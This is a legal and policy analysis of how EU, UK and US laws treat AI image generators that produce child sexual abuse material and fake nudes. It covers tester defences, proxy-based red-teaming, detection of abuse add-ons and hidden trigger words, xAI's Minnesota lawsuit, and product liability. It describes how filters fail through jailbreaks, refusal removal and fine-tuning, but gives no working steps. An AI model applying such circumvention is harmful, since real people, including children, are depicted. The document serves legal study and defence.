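The Article 2(8) exclusion covers testing and development before release, whoever does the work. A company can attack its unreleased photo editor for months without the ban applying. The exclusion ends for that version at launch but applies again to development of the next one. If the company invites 5,000 members of the public to try the editor on their holiday photographs, even in what it calls a beta, it is probably testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover.

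Publishing a research model does not automatically bring it under the ban. Under Recital 25 of the European Union's original AI Act (2024), the Act applies when research leads to a system that someone places on the market or puts into service. A university that gives a model away may not be acting commercially, and model weights alone are probably not a system. The research exemption therefore ends most clearly when the university, or a company it works with, supplies a usable system commercially or gives one to a deployer for first use.

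Unrestricted downloads are harder to classify. The university may still have only scientific aims, but it knows that other people will use the model for any purpose they like. Its claim to a sole research purpose is much stronger if it gives the weights only to researchers who agree to use them for research. In either case, a company that builds a product on the model can't rely on the university's exclusion.

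Both exclusions apply only to the AI Act. A laboratory that generates CSAM can be outside the Act and still commit a crime.

### The "without right" defence

The ban's third tier, read literally, could cover safety testers, because a professional who tries to make a system produce CSAM is using it for that purpose, even if the aim is to fix it. Under Recital 13 (EUR-Lex), however, the ban should not prevent the supply or use of a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The recital's examples include legitimate red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and evaluating whether the system complies with the ban.

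The phrase "without right" comes from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish certain conduct when it meets that description. According to the directive's recitals, the phrase allows member states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, but does not oblige them to do so.

A company might have testers in two member states, only one of which recognises a defence for safety testing. The tester in that state can lawfully run a test, while a colleague in the other state could go to prison for running the same test. It may be unclear which law applies if the first tester types the prompt but a server in the other state generates the picture.

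Recital 13 names compliance testing as an example, but it refers to defences under national law, so it does not clearly make such testing lawful everywhere. Even on a generous reading, the recital would protect testers only from penalties under the ban, because Recital 15 confirms that the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution.

The recital also covers only tests of whether a system complies with the ban. A scientist studying why refusals fail, without assessing any particular product, might fall outside it. No similar exception exists for non-consensual intimate material, so people who test for fake nudes should use consenting adults or invented people.

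### Authorised testers in the UK

British law used to prevent companies from testing whether an AI system could make CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or at least put them at serious legal risk for doing so, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows ministers to create defences for testers they have authorised. The tester must be investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create such material, or whether people could use it that way.

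Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but it does not have to approve each tester.

Section 111 does not protect a tester until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the government to authorise a "small number" of organisations. AISI says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it will help design conditions that keep images from leaking, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

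The scheme can cover many offences, including making indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults. It does not cover the section 99 offence of making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images, so someone who fine-tunes a model to test how easily it learns to make such images may need to rely on section 99's own defence, unless ministers extend the scheme to that offence.

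Researchers without authorisation will face a further risk when section 72 takes effect, because merely possessing a generator adapted for CSAM will be a crime. People who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime will have a defence. It is not limited to the police, so a university that screens add-ons for a hosting site might be able to use it, but the university could not be sure until a court had decided the point.

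### The position in the United States

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that US federal law has no general exception for people who test models for CSAM. One federal possession offence has a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but not a company that plans thousands of attempts to generate one.

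Pfefferkorn explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the US Constitution protects AI-generated sexual images of children if they show no real child and are not obscene. Testers can't safely rely on this protection, because they don't know in advance whether an image will resemble a real child or whether a jury would consider it obscene.

Arkansas is among the states that exempt adversarial testing, but a tester there can still face federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Mithani that the Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute legitimate testers. The department adopted a similar policy for good-faith computer security research in 2022. A later administration could withdraw such a promise, so she would prefer Congress to pass a narrow law.

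In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who follow set rules (Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*). Two bills in Congress deal with related problems:

- The US Congress' *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. According to BillTrack50, it would protect only approved vendors that have contracts with those agencies.
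- Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* describes a bill that would give limited protection to companies that look for CSAM in their training data.

Neither bill is aimed at people who test what a finished model can generate.

### Testing without making illegal material

Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, suggests checking whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw naked adults, both of which are lawful. If it can do both, Thorn assumes it can combine them. The check is legal and inexpensive, but nearly every capable image model without filters would fail it. It also doesn't show whether a product's filters would block the combination, and a model that passes may still have traces of an ability it seems to lack.

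A tester can instead use a harmless proxy, such as the child wearing glasses in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues. They propose calling a model secure if an attacker would need an unreasonably long time, perhaps 20 years, to get the image they want. The time required is

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

where *t*₁ is the time needed to alter the model, *t*₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and *Q* is the number of pictures needed for a high chance of success.

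If one picture in a million succeeds, an attacker needs about three million pictures for a 95% chance of at least one success. At ten seconds each, that takes almost a year on one computer but three and a half days on 100. Creţu and colleagues warn that offenders are highly motivated and may share the cost of computing. They conclude that a low *Q* is enough to show that a defence is too weak, but a high *Q* may not show that it is adequate.

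Proxies also leave out important features of the real material. The pictures in the experiment all showed faces, and any visible bodies were clothed, but offenders may want particular poses or pictures without a face. The researchers chose glasses as the proxy because, like abuse, they change how a child appears in the picture. The researchers can't check whether both are equally easy to generate, because that would mean making CSAM.

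Testing a model's original weights also reveals little about what people can do with the model after altering them. Creţu's team used Sprigatito, a cartoon creature, to imitate perfect filtering. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the creature wearing glasses.

Hosting sites need to find dangerous add-ons without trying them out. Suriyakumar and colleagues, including researchers from Thorn, developed a method that feeds random noise through a model with the add-on attached and records activity inside the network without ever producing a picture. A second program compares this record with records from add-ons the researchers have already classified.

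The method identified all 126 CSAM add-ons in the study, which the team had accessed through authorised organisations. It wrongly flagged between less than 1% and about 4% of harmless add-ons, depending on the image model. For one image model, the team had only 18 CSAM add-ons, too few to rule out the method missing about 15% in practice.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for a large site. If 100 of 100,000 new add-ons were for CSAM and the method wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the site would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 correct ones. Someone would have to investigate the flagged add-ons, again without generating pictures.

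*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a simpler approach that examines an add-on's weights without running the model. It can partly recover what the add-on was trained to show, even if its creator hid that ability behind a secret trigger word. Methods like these are useful for screening uploads, but they don't test a hosted product's filters. The method from Suriyakumar's team also isn't designed to detect two add-ons that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

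### Three cases

A university removes the refusals from an image chatbot to study how they work, then publishes the altered model. If it publishes only the weights, for free, it is probably outside the EU ban. If it also opens a public website where anyone can make pictures, the website is an AI system, and the university has a weaker claim that the site serves only research. The ban would apply if the website was part of a commercial activity, such as promoting a company the university had founded. The university would then probably breach the second tier, because it deliberately removed a safeguard without replacing it.

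According to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), researchers responsible for a model are also among those who may face personal criminal liability for CSAM that users make with it. The model's intended purpose and the rules for moderating its output can affect their liability. The university could reduce the risk by publishing its findings but sharing the weights only with researchers whose identity and project it has checked.

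The second case is a company that tests its own image system. Before launch, Article 2(8) keeps this work outside the ban. After launch, the company can test for fake nudes using photographs of staff who consent, though it should make sure they feel free to refuse. To test for CSAM, it needs a defence under national law or, in the UK, an authorisation. Without either, it should use proxies and test its prompt filter with the image generator switched off so that no picture is produced, though this would leave the output filter untested. Thorn's engineers depend on partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM, and waiting for their feedback slows the work.

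An independent researcher who tests another company's system without permission has the weakest protection. Recital 13 does not say the provider must agree, but a researcher who tries to generate CSAM still needs a defence under national law. Testing with a photograph of a consenting adult avoids the ban but may break the provider's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that the provider could then close the researcher's account or take legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers.

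### A broad safe harbour or a licence

A broad safe harbour would protect anyone who tested in good faith and followed published rules. Many more people could then look for weaknesses, including academics and journalists whom a company would never hire. Outsiders tested Grok and the editors on Hugging Face, and the companies involved had reasons not to publicise such results. Testers could also examine a new system on the day it appeared, without waiting for a licence.

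The main danger is that offenders could claim to be testers. Someone caught with 500 generated abuse images could produce a research plan, and prosecutors might have to prove it was a sham. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also the independent researchers who have the most reason to publish unfavorable results.

Licensing, the approach the UK scheme takes, lets the government check testers in advance, inspect how they store and delete images, and stop those who break the rules. However, a few licensed testers can't examine every model on a site that hosts millions, and a government could refuse licences to its critics or to organisations that can't afford the fees.

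Allowing companies to test their models also doesn't require them to do it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament, that would have required online services to assess the risk of people using them to create child abuse images. Section 72 as enacted does not include that duty.

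The best arrangement is probably a broad safe harbour for tests that create no illegal material and a licence for those that might. The safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans when they use proxies or consenting adults. Licences for CSAM tests should be available to universities and charities as well as AI companies, with public money to cover the fees, so that some testers don't depend on the companies they examine.

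## Laws that rest on intent alone or on capability alone

The EU's three tiers combine tests of purpose, foreseeability and safeguards. Texas and Minnesota have passed simpler laws. Liability in Texas depends on what the developer intended, while in Minnesota it depends on what users can make with the product. In 2024, California's legislature tried a third design, a duty of care that continued after others altered a model.

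### Texas and "sole intent"

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 552.057 bars anyone from developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing or distributing images that violate the state's criminal code sections on child pornography or sexual deepfakes, or of helping others to produce them.

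The word "sole" makes this ban very narrow. The nudifying app's owner could claim to have a lawful aim as well, because some customers are adults who want nude pictures of themselves. The state could point out that the app is advertised as working on anyone, but it would have to show that the owner had no other aim. That would be even harder if the owner added a hairstyle editor. The image editor is plainly outside the ban, despite its lack of filters and regardless of how many complaints it receives, because its provider wants to sell edits of holiday pictures.

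The rule for chatbots that pose as children in sexual conversations is a little broader, because it applies to a developer who acts intentionally even if the developer also has other aims. A Texas House amendment would have covered any chatbot "capable of engaging" in such conversations, while the final act covers one that "engages" in them. The earlier wording was close to a capability test and could have covered many general-purpose chatbots.

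A developer also isn't liable if another person uses its system in a way the act prohibits. This protection adds little for sexual images, because a developer already hasn't broken the law unless illegal material was its "sole" aim. A developer with that aim breaks the law by building the system, whatever users do later.

The act has a defence for developers who discover a violation through their own testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. An internal review can also count if the developer substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Companies therefore have less reason to fear that a test report they commission will be used as evidence against them. However, the defence is a poor fit for a ban based on intent, because a company should already know its own sole purpose without red-teaming. It also doesn't expressly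 require developers to fix what they find. Because the defence applies only to penalties under the act, a tester who generates CSAM could still face criminal charges.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and victims cannot sue under them. The attorney general must first give the developer 60 days to correct the violation. It is unclear how a developer would correct a bad intention, but it might try adding some lawful functions and changing company policy. A developer who does nothing faces a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected, and up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. For a very small firm, these penalties could be harsher than those under the EU ban. Three days at the top daily rate would exceed the €70,000 maximum for an app with a turnover of €1 million.

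### Minnesota and what users can make

Minnesota's law, *H.F.No. 1606*, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on a user's behalf. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to that person. The law also bans advertising such a service.

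The law does not mention the provider's purpose or knowledge, or the consent of the person shown, and it does not list safeguards as a defence. A provider might argue that it doesn't "allow" what its filters try to block, but xAI reads the law as imposing strict liability whenever a user manages to make the image. When xAI raised this in court, the state replied that xAI knew how much illegal material its users were making and had failed to stop it. The state did not say that good filters would protect a company.

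The law's one exception covers services that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in controlling the output. Lawmakers probably had programs like Photoshop in mind, where someone has to paint or assemble a fake nude by hand. The provider of a well-filtered AI editor could also try to use the exception, by arguing that only a skilled person could devise a working jailbreak. That argument would fail once someone published the jailbreak, because copying a prompt takes no skill.

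Minnesota's law is wider than the EU ban in some respects. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes its definition of intimate parts, which includes the groin, the inner thigh and the breast, so many of the bikini pictures that users made with Grok could count. The law is narrower in another respect, because it protects only identifiable people. It does not cover a wholly synthetic abuse image of a child who does not exist, although criminal law may.

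The maximum civil penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. An earlier draft, which the Minnesota House Research Department summarised, made that amount the minimum. If 60 people got fake nudes from the filtered image editor in a year, its provider could owe up to $30 million under the final law. Under the EU ban, it would probably owe nothing if its safeguards were adequate.

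### The six example systems under each law

The table shows the Minnesota law as if it were in force, although a court has put it on hold. In the cases it covers, the developer of the open-weight model publishes only weights, and the hobbyist publishes only the add-on file.

| System | EU | Texas | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudifying app | Unlawful (first tier) | Unclear | Unlawful |
| Unfiltered image editor | Unlawful (second tier) | Lawful | Unlawful |
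| Filtered image editor | Probably lawful | Lawful | Probably unlawful when a filter fails |
| Open-weight image model | Probably outside the ban | Lawful | Unclear |
| Undressing add-on | Probably outside the ban | Unclear | Probably unlawful |
| Research model | Outside the ban | Lawful | Unlawful if staff undress a real person with it |

The nudifying app is the easiest case in the EU and Minnesota. In Texas, its owner might escape liability by proving, or just making it plausible, that the app also serves consenting adults, even though the law is aimed at this kind of product.

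The laws differ most clearly over the two photo editors. Both are lawful in Texas because neither provider wants its editor to make fake nudes, but both can be unlawful in Minnesota because users sometimes get fake nudes from them anyway. Only the EU ban treats the two differently, which directly rewards the second provider for its filters.

Under Texas law, the developer of the open-weight image model would not be responsible because it released the model for general use. The EU ban probably doesn't apply because bare weights are not an AI system. Minnesota's law covers "software", which might include a file of weights, and the developer arguably still owns the model after others have copied it. The outcome could depend on the skill exception. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House, describes the exception as covering a human creator who directs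 and controls the output. Installing a model takes some technical knowledge, but typing "remove her dress" involves little artistic control.

The add-on's creator has an obviously prohibited aim, so Texas's law could apply to them if a court accepted that a file of extra weights is an AI system. It would not matter there that the creator was a hobbyist who gave the file away, whereas in the EU both facts help keep the creator outside the ban. Minnesota's wording fits the add-on best, because offering a file for download allows others to use it. The site hosting the add-on could also be liable, though the law leaves in place Section 230, a federal rule that often protects websites from liability for what their users post.

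The research model shows a drawback of Minnesota's approach, which has no exception for research or safety testing. The EU excludes systems that serve only scientific research, and the university in Texas has no unlawful aim. Under Minnesota's approach, the university could be liable if a researcher tested the model on a consenting colleague's photograph, even though using consenting adults is the usual way to test for fake nudes without harming anyone.

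### xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's legislature passed the law by 197 votes to 1 across both houses, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect, and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure to stop the state from enforcing it. Judge Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused the request on 31 July because he thought a company that waits nearly three months to sue probably doesn't face immediate harm.

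The law took effect on 1 August. On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "steeply" favoured the state, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, and Miller (2026) reported that Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal.

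On appeal, the Eighth Circuit disagreed and put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI's case continues, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges considering such a request normally weigh the challenger's chance of winning, so the order is encouraging for xAI. But it isn't a ruling that the law violates the Constitution, and it is unclear which argument persuaded the judges.

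The law had already led xAI to modify Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota by the time Frank considered the injunction, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pictures as well as words, but not obscenity or child pornography made with real children. Courts have also upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. xAI accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and spreading nudes of others without their consent, but objects that the state's law also bans a great deal of lawful expression.

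xAI's examples include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. At the hearing on 19 August, its lawyer added that the state would punish the company for letting a user undress themselves in a photo, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026). The US Justice Department filed a statement that made a similar point without taking a side on the injunction. Federal law on intimate images requires knowledge, applies to adults only where they did not consent, and exempts matters of public concern. Minnesota's law has none of these limits.

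The level of scrutiny could decide the case. If the law restricts speech because of its content, the court applies strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. If the law is content-neutral, the state only has to show that it serves a substantial interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Because xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law, it must also show that the law's unconstitutional applications are numerous compared with its legitimate ones.

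In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies mainly that the law regulates a tool. Selling lock picks is not speech, even if a buyer uses them to break into a bookshop, and courts have treated software that unlocks copyrighted films the same way. On this view, Grok's users may be speaking when they make a picture, but xAI is not. The state adds that xAI can't speak on those users' behalf either, because it forbids them to make such pictures and has sued some who did.

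The comparison with lock picks is not very convincing. A lock pick opens a lock whatever is in the building, but a court has to look at what a picture shows to decide whether a provider broke Minnesota's law. A Supreme Court case about advertising signs partly supports the state, because the Court accepted that a rule can be content-neutral even if an official has to read the message to apply it. But that rule depended on where a sign stood in relation to the business it advertised, while Minnesota's depends on nudity.

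The state also argues that the law leaves people other ways to say the same thing. An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop. This is reasonable for ordinary nudes, but a patient needs to see before breast surgery how her body would look afterward, and a camera can't show her that. A satirist without Photoshop skills would lose the easiest way to make the picture.

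The state's arguments about satire are also hard to reconcile. The state argues that the law exempts parody altogether, because nobody would believe that the intimate part in an obvious joke was real. But it also argues that a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool. If the law exempted all such jokes, the choice of tool would not matter. A joke may also be believable, as when a picture gives a politician a realistic bare chest.

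The state has a stronger case on the scale of the problem. In a lawsuit against a user, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American centre that collects reports of child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures cover all its users, not just Minnesotans, and a report does not prove a crime. Even so, xAI gave the court no comparable figures for the lawful pictures it says the law would suppress. The figures also weaken xAI's argument that existing laws are enough, because those laws were already in force when users made the images.

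Those laws mostly help after somebody has found an image, but the state argues that the harm begins when the system makes it. Molly Kelly, whose husband's best friend had made fake pornography of her, told lawmakers that she stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. According to testimony the state cites, more than half of victims don't know who made the images, so a law aimed only at users would often leave them with nobody to pursue.

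xAI's lawyer suggested adding consent and distribution to the law, or a safe harbour for platforms that act in good faith. A requirement of non-consent would answer the objection about people who undress themselves. Minnesota's lawmakers had a model for it, since in 2020 the state's Supreme Court upheld a law on sharing real intimate images that applied only without consent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* criticises them for ignoring this. Requiring distribution would be a much bigger concession, because it would leave out the man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour and keeps it.

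A guest on MPR News (2026) compared Minnesota's case with one over a California law on deceptive election material. A court blocked much of the California law in 2025, but the guest thought Minnesota probably has a stronger case because California was restricting political speech. The comparison helps Minnesota most when the image is a realistic nude of a private person, and least when it shows a shirtless politician.

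### The EU's answer in recital 14

EU lawmakers faced a similar objection under different rules. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. A law may limit these rights if the limit is proportionate, meaning roughly that it pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. In Recital 14 of the regulation, lawmakers defended the ban as proportionate, partly on the grounds that providers without a prohibited purpose only have to take reasonable and adequate measures.

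This reasoning addresses xAI's complaint about strict liability, because a provider in the EU can keep offering a capable image editor that someone will eventually misuse, as long as its safeguards are good enough. Other limits in the ban address most of xAI's examples. The ban allows consensual pictures and excludes swimwear, and its definition of intimate material covers only female breasts, so a picture of a shirtless politician would not qualify.

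The recital does not fully resolve the objection, because a rule requiring safeguards encourages filters that can restrict expression, especially when "adequate" is so vague. Users in the EU may therefore be unable to generate some lawful images, though probably fewer than if every filter failure were illegal.

xAI could also use the EU ban in an American court, as an example of a less restrictive law. Minnesota would reply that an alternative counts only if it works at least as well, and the EU ban took effect too recently for anyone to know whether it does.

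### A duty that follows altered versions

Neither Texas nor Minnesota has a clear rule for a developer whose model someone else alters. California's Senate Bill 1047 had one, but only for catastrophic harms, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It would not have applied to fake nudes, though its structure could suit a law on them.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm from the model or its "derivatives", which included unaltered copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned on a modest scale. Fine-tuning that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million created a new covered model, and whoever did it took on the developer's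 duties.

A hobbyist's add-on would be far below that threshold, so under such a rule the original developer would remain responsible for taking care, but would not be automatically liable for every add-on. A court would ask what the developer did before release, for example whether it had tested how easily someone could fine-tune the model to undress people, and whether it had published the weights anyway after learning that ten minutes' work was enough. The bill's duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, because nobody can recall a downloaded file.

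Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't foresee everything strangers will do, and that the safest response would be not to publish weights. Reasonable care doesn't require a developer to foresee everything, which weakens the first objection. The second is more serious for image models, because if cheap fine-tuning can always restore the ability to draw naked bodies, a court might decide that no open release of a capable image model is reasonable. A law that borrowed this design would need to specify which precautions are enough.

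Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. His first objection applies strongly to fake nudes, since the models people use to make them often run on a home computer.

Exactly a year later he signed a replacement, Senate Bill 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whistleblower protections and a written safety plan, which the largest developers must publish and follow. They must also report serious safety incidents. The law dropped the general duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the responsibility for other people's derivatives. New York's RAISE Act changed similarly. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created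 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor replaced that ban with transparency and reporting duties close to California's.

### Choosing between the rules

The best argument for an intent rule is that a company can know in advance whether it is complying. It knows its own aims and doesn't have to predict what users will type or guess which filters a regulator will consider adequate. The rule also gives companies little reason to block lawful pictures. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover most of the companies that could prevent fake nudes, because they don't want them made. If xAI was merely careless when it added image editing to Grok, the Texas ban would not have applied, though the harm to the women in the pictures would have been the same.

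A capability rule protects those women better. They don't need internal messages to prove what a company wanted, or an expert to explain the state of the art. It also gives providers a reason to keep improving their safeguards. In the earlier example, the provider could reasonably decline to spend €4 million on an extra layer of checks to prevent 40 fake nudes. If each one could bring a $500,000 penalty, those 40 could cost it $20 million, far more than the checks.

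But that incentive works only on companies that expect to pay the penalties. A careful provider might stop offering edits to photographs of people in Minnesota, while an anonymous website abroad carried on. Consenting adults and doctors would lose a lawful tool, and people who wanted fake nudes could still make them on the foreign site. Heavy penalties for every provider are hard to justify if they mainly drive out the careful ones.

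The safeguards rule avoids these results, but its application is less predictable, so a small company may have to pay for legal advice that a Texas developer wouldn't need. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage with guidelines and published decisions. Guidance cannot, however, make the Texas ban cover a careless provider, and it could help a careful provider in Minnesota only if the courts accepted a reading of "allow" that the state has not offered.

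Minnesota could make two changes to its law and still keep most of its protection. It could limit the ban to images made without the consent of the person shown, and give a defence to providers who prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent such images, as the UK does for suppliers of intimate image generators. This defence would not have protected xAI at New Year, when a plain request was often enough to generate such an image.

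## Who compensates the person harmed

A fine under the EU ban goes into a public budget, so a woman whose colleague used the unfiltered image editor to undress her in a photo would receive none of it. The decision to impose the fine might give her useful evidence, but to be compensated she needs her own claim against someone who can pay.

The AI Act doesn't give the person harmed a right to compensation. Recital 16 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* preserves national remedies that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity, but does not add to them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's breach of duty and what its AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of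 agreement. Victims in the EU therefore have to rely on product liability, data protection law and the ordinary civil law of each country.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage that their defective products cause, even if they were careful. It covers software, including software that runs on a company's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Anyone who suffers such damage can claim compensation, so the woman in the picture doesn't need to have bought or used the editor.

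The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Image editors already on sale stay under rules from 1985, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. A large enough update can bring an older system under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If a 2027 update let a chatbot from 2025 edit photographs of people, a victim could argue that the update had changed the chatbot's purpose and created a new danger.

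A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a clause forbidding fake nudes would not stop the unfiltered editor from being defective. A product such as the nudifying app can be defective even though it does exactly what its buyers want, because the test concerns safety rather than fitness for use.

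Providers will probably argue that a crime is not a "reasonably foreseeable use", and the recitals partly support them. Recital 31 includes misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives as examples a distracted machine operator and a child. Recital 46 refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", though in a passage about obvious malfunctions, such as an exploding bottle.

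The victim has a good reply in Article 13, under which a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. Hacking is usually a crime, so the directive can't exclude every product that becomes dangerous only when a criminal uses it. But Article 13 helps only after the victim has shown that the product was defective. It stops the provider from passing its liability to the user, but doesn't settle how much protection against users the public may expect.

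The EU ban could settle that question. An editor that breaches the second tier arguably lacks the safety that EU law requires. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage suffered. Recital 11 of the regulation that introduced the ban mentions lasting psychological harm to victims, which suggests the ban is meant to protect against such harm. A provider could reply that Article 5 prohibits a practice rather than setting a product safety requirement. That argument seems weak for the second tier, which makes the sale of a system depend on its safeguards.

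A provider might also argue that the harm came from a picture, and pictures are information. The directive excludes information, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But the victim's complaint is that the software was defective because it turned an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and the picture is the result of that defect.

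### Harm without a diagnosis

The directive's main limit for victims of fake nudes is the kind of damage it covers. It covers damage to property and data, death, and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to recital 21, psychological damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A privacy infringement alone does not qualify.

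Suppose a colleague uses an AI image editor to make fake nudes of two women. A doctor diagnoses one of them with depression. She can claim for therapy and lost earnings, and for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it. The other is humiliated and stops going to staff events, but does not become ill. She has no claim under the directive, although the editor failed in the same way both times. The rule also favours people who can see a psychiatrist quickly.

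Compensation for a victim who qualifies has no cap, and a company can't limit its liability by contract. The victim normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

### Getting evidence from the provider

A victim can't inspect a company's filters. Under Article 9, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. This might include test reports, complaints from other victims and the record of the prompts. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the editor was defective.

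Two further presumptions may help her. If the editor is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she does not have to explain how the model works. The provider can try to rebut either presumption.

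These rules help a victim only if she knows whom to sue. Article 9 applies to a defendant in a case she has already started, but many victims have only a picture that could have come from many different apps. Watermarks or payment records may identify the system, but she may need the police to find them.

If the provider is outside the EU, the person harmed can sue its importer or its authorised representative, where it has one. If she can't identify any responsible business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. An online platform is in the same position if it presents the product in a way that would make an average consumer think the platform, or a trader it controls, was supplying it. App stores will probably deny doing this, since they normally show the developer's name.

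### Free software and altered models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts the undressing add-on for free will probably rely on this exclusion. A company that gives software away in exchange for users' personal data is usually acting commercially, so it usually can't rely on the exclusion.

The developer of the open-weight image model may have more trouble because its licence forbids illegal use. Recital 14 describes free software as software that anyone may run, copy and change, so a court could decide that the licence is too restrictive to qualify. That would be an odd result, since it would put a developer in a worse position for forbidding illegal use.

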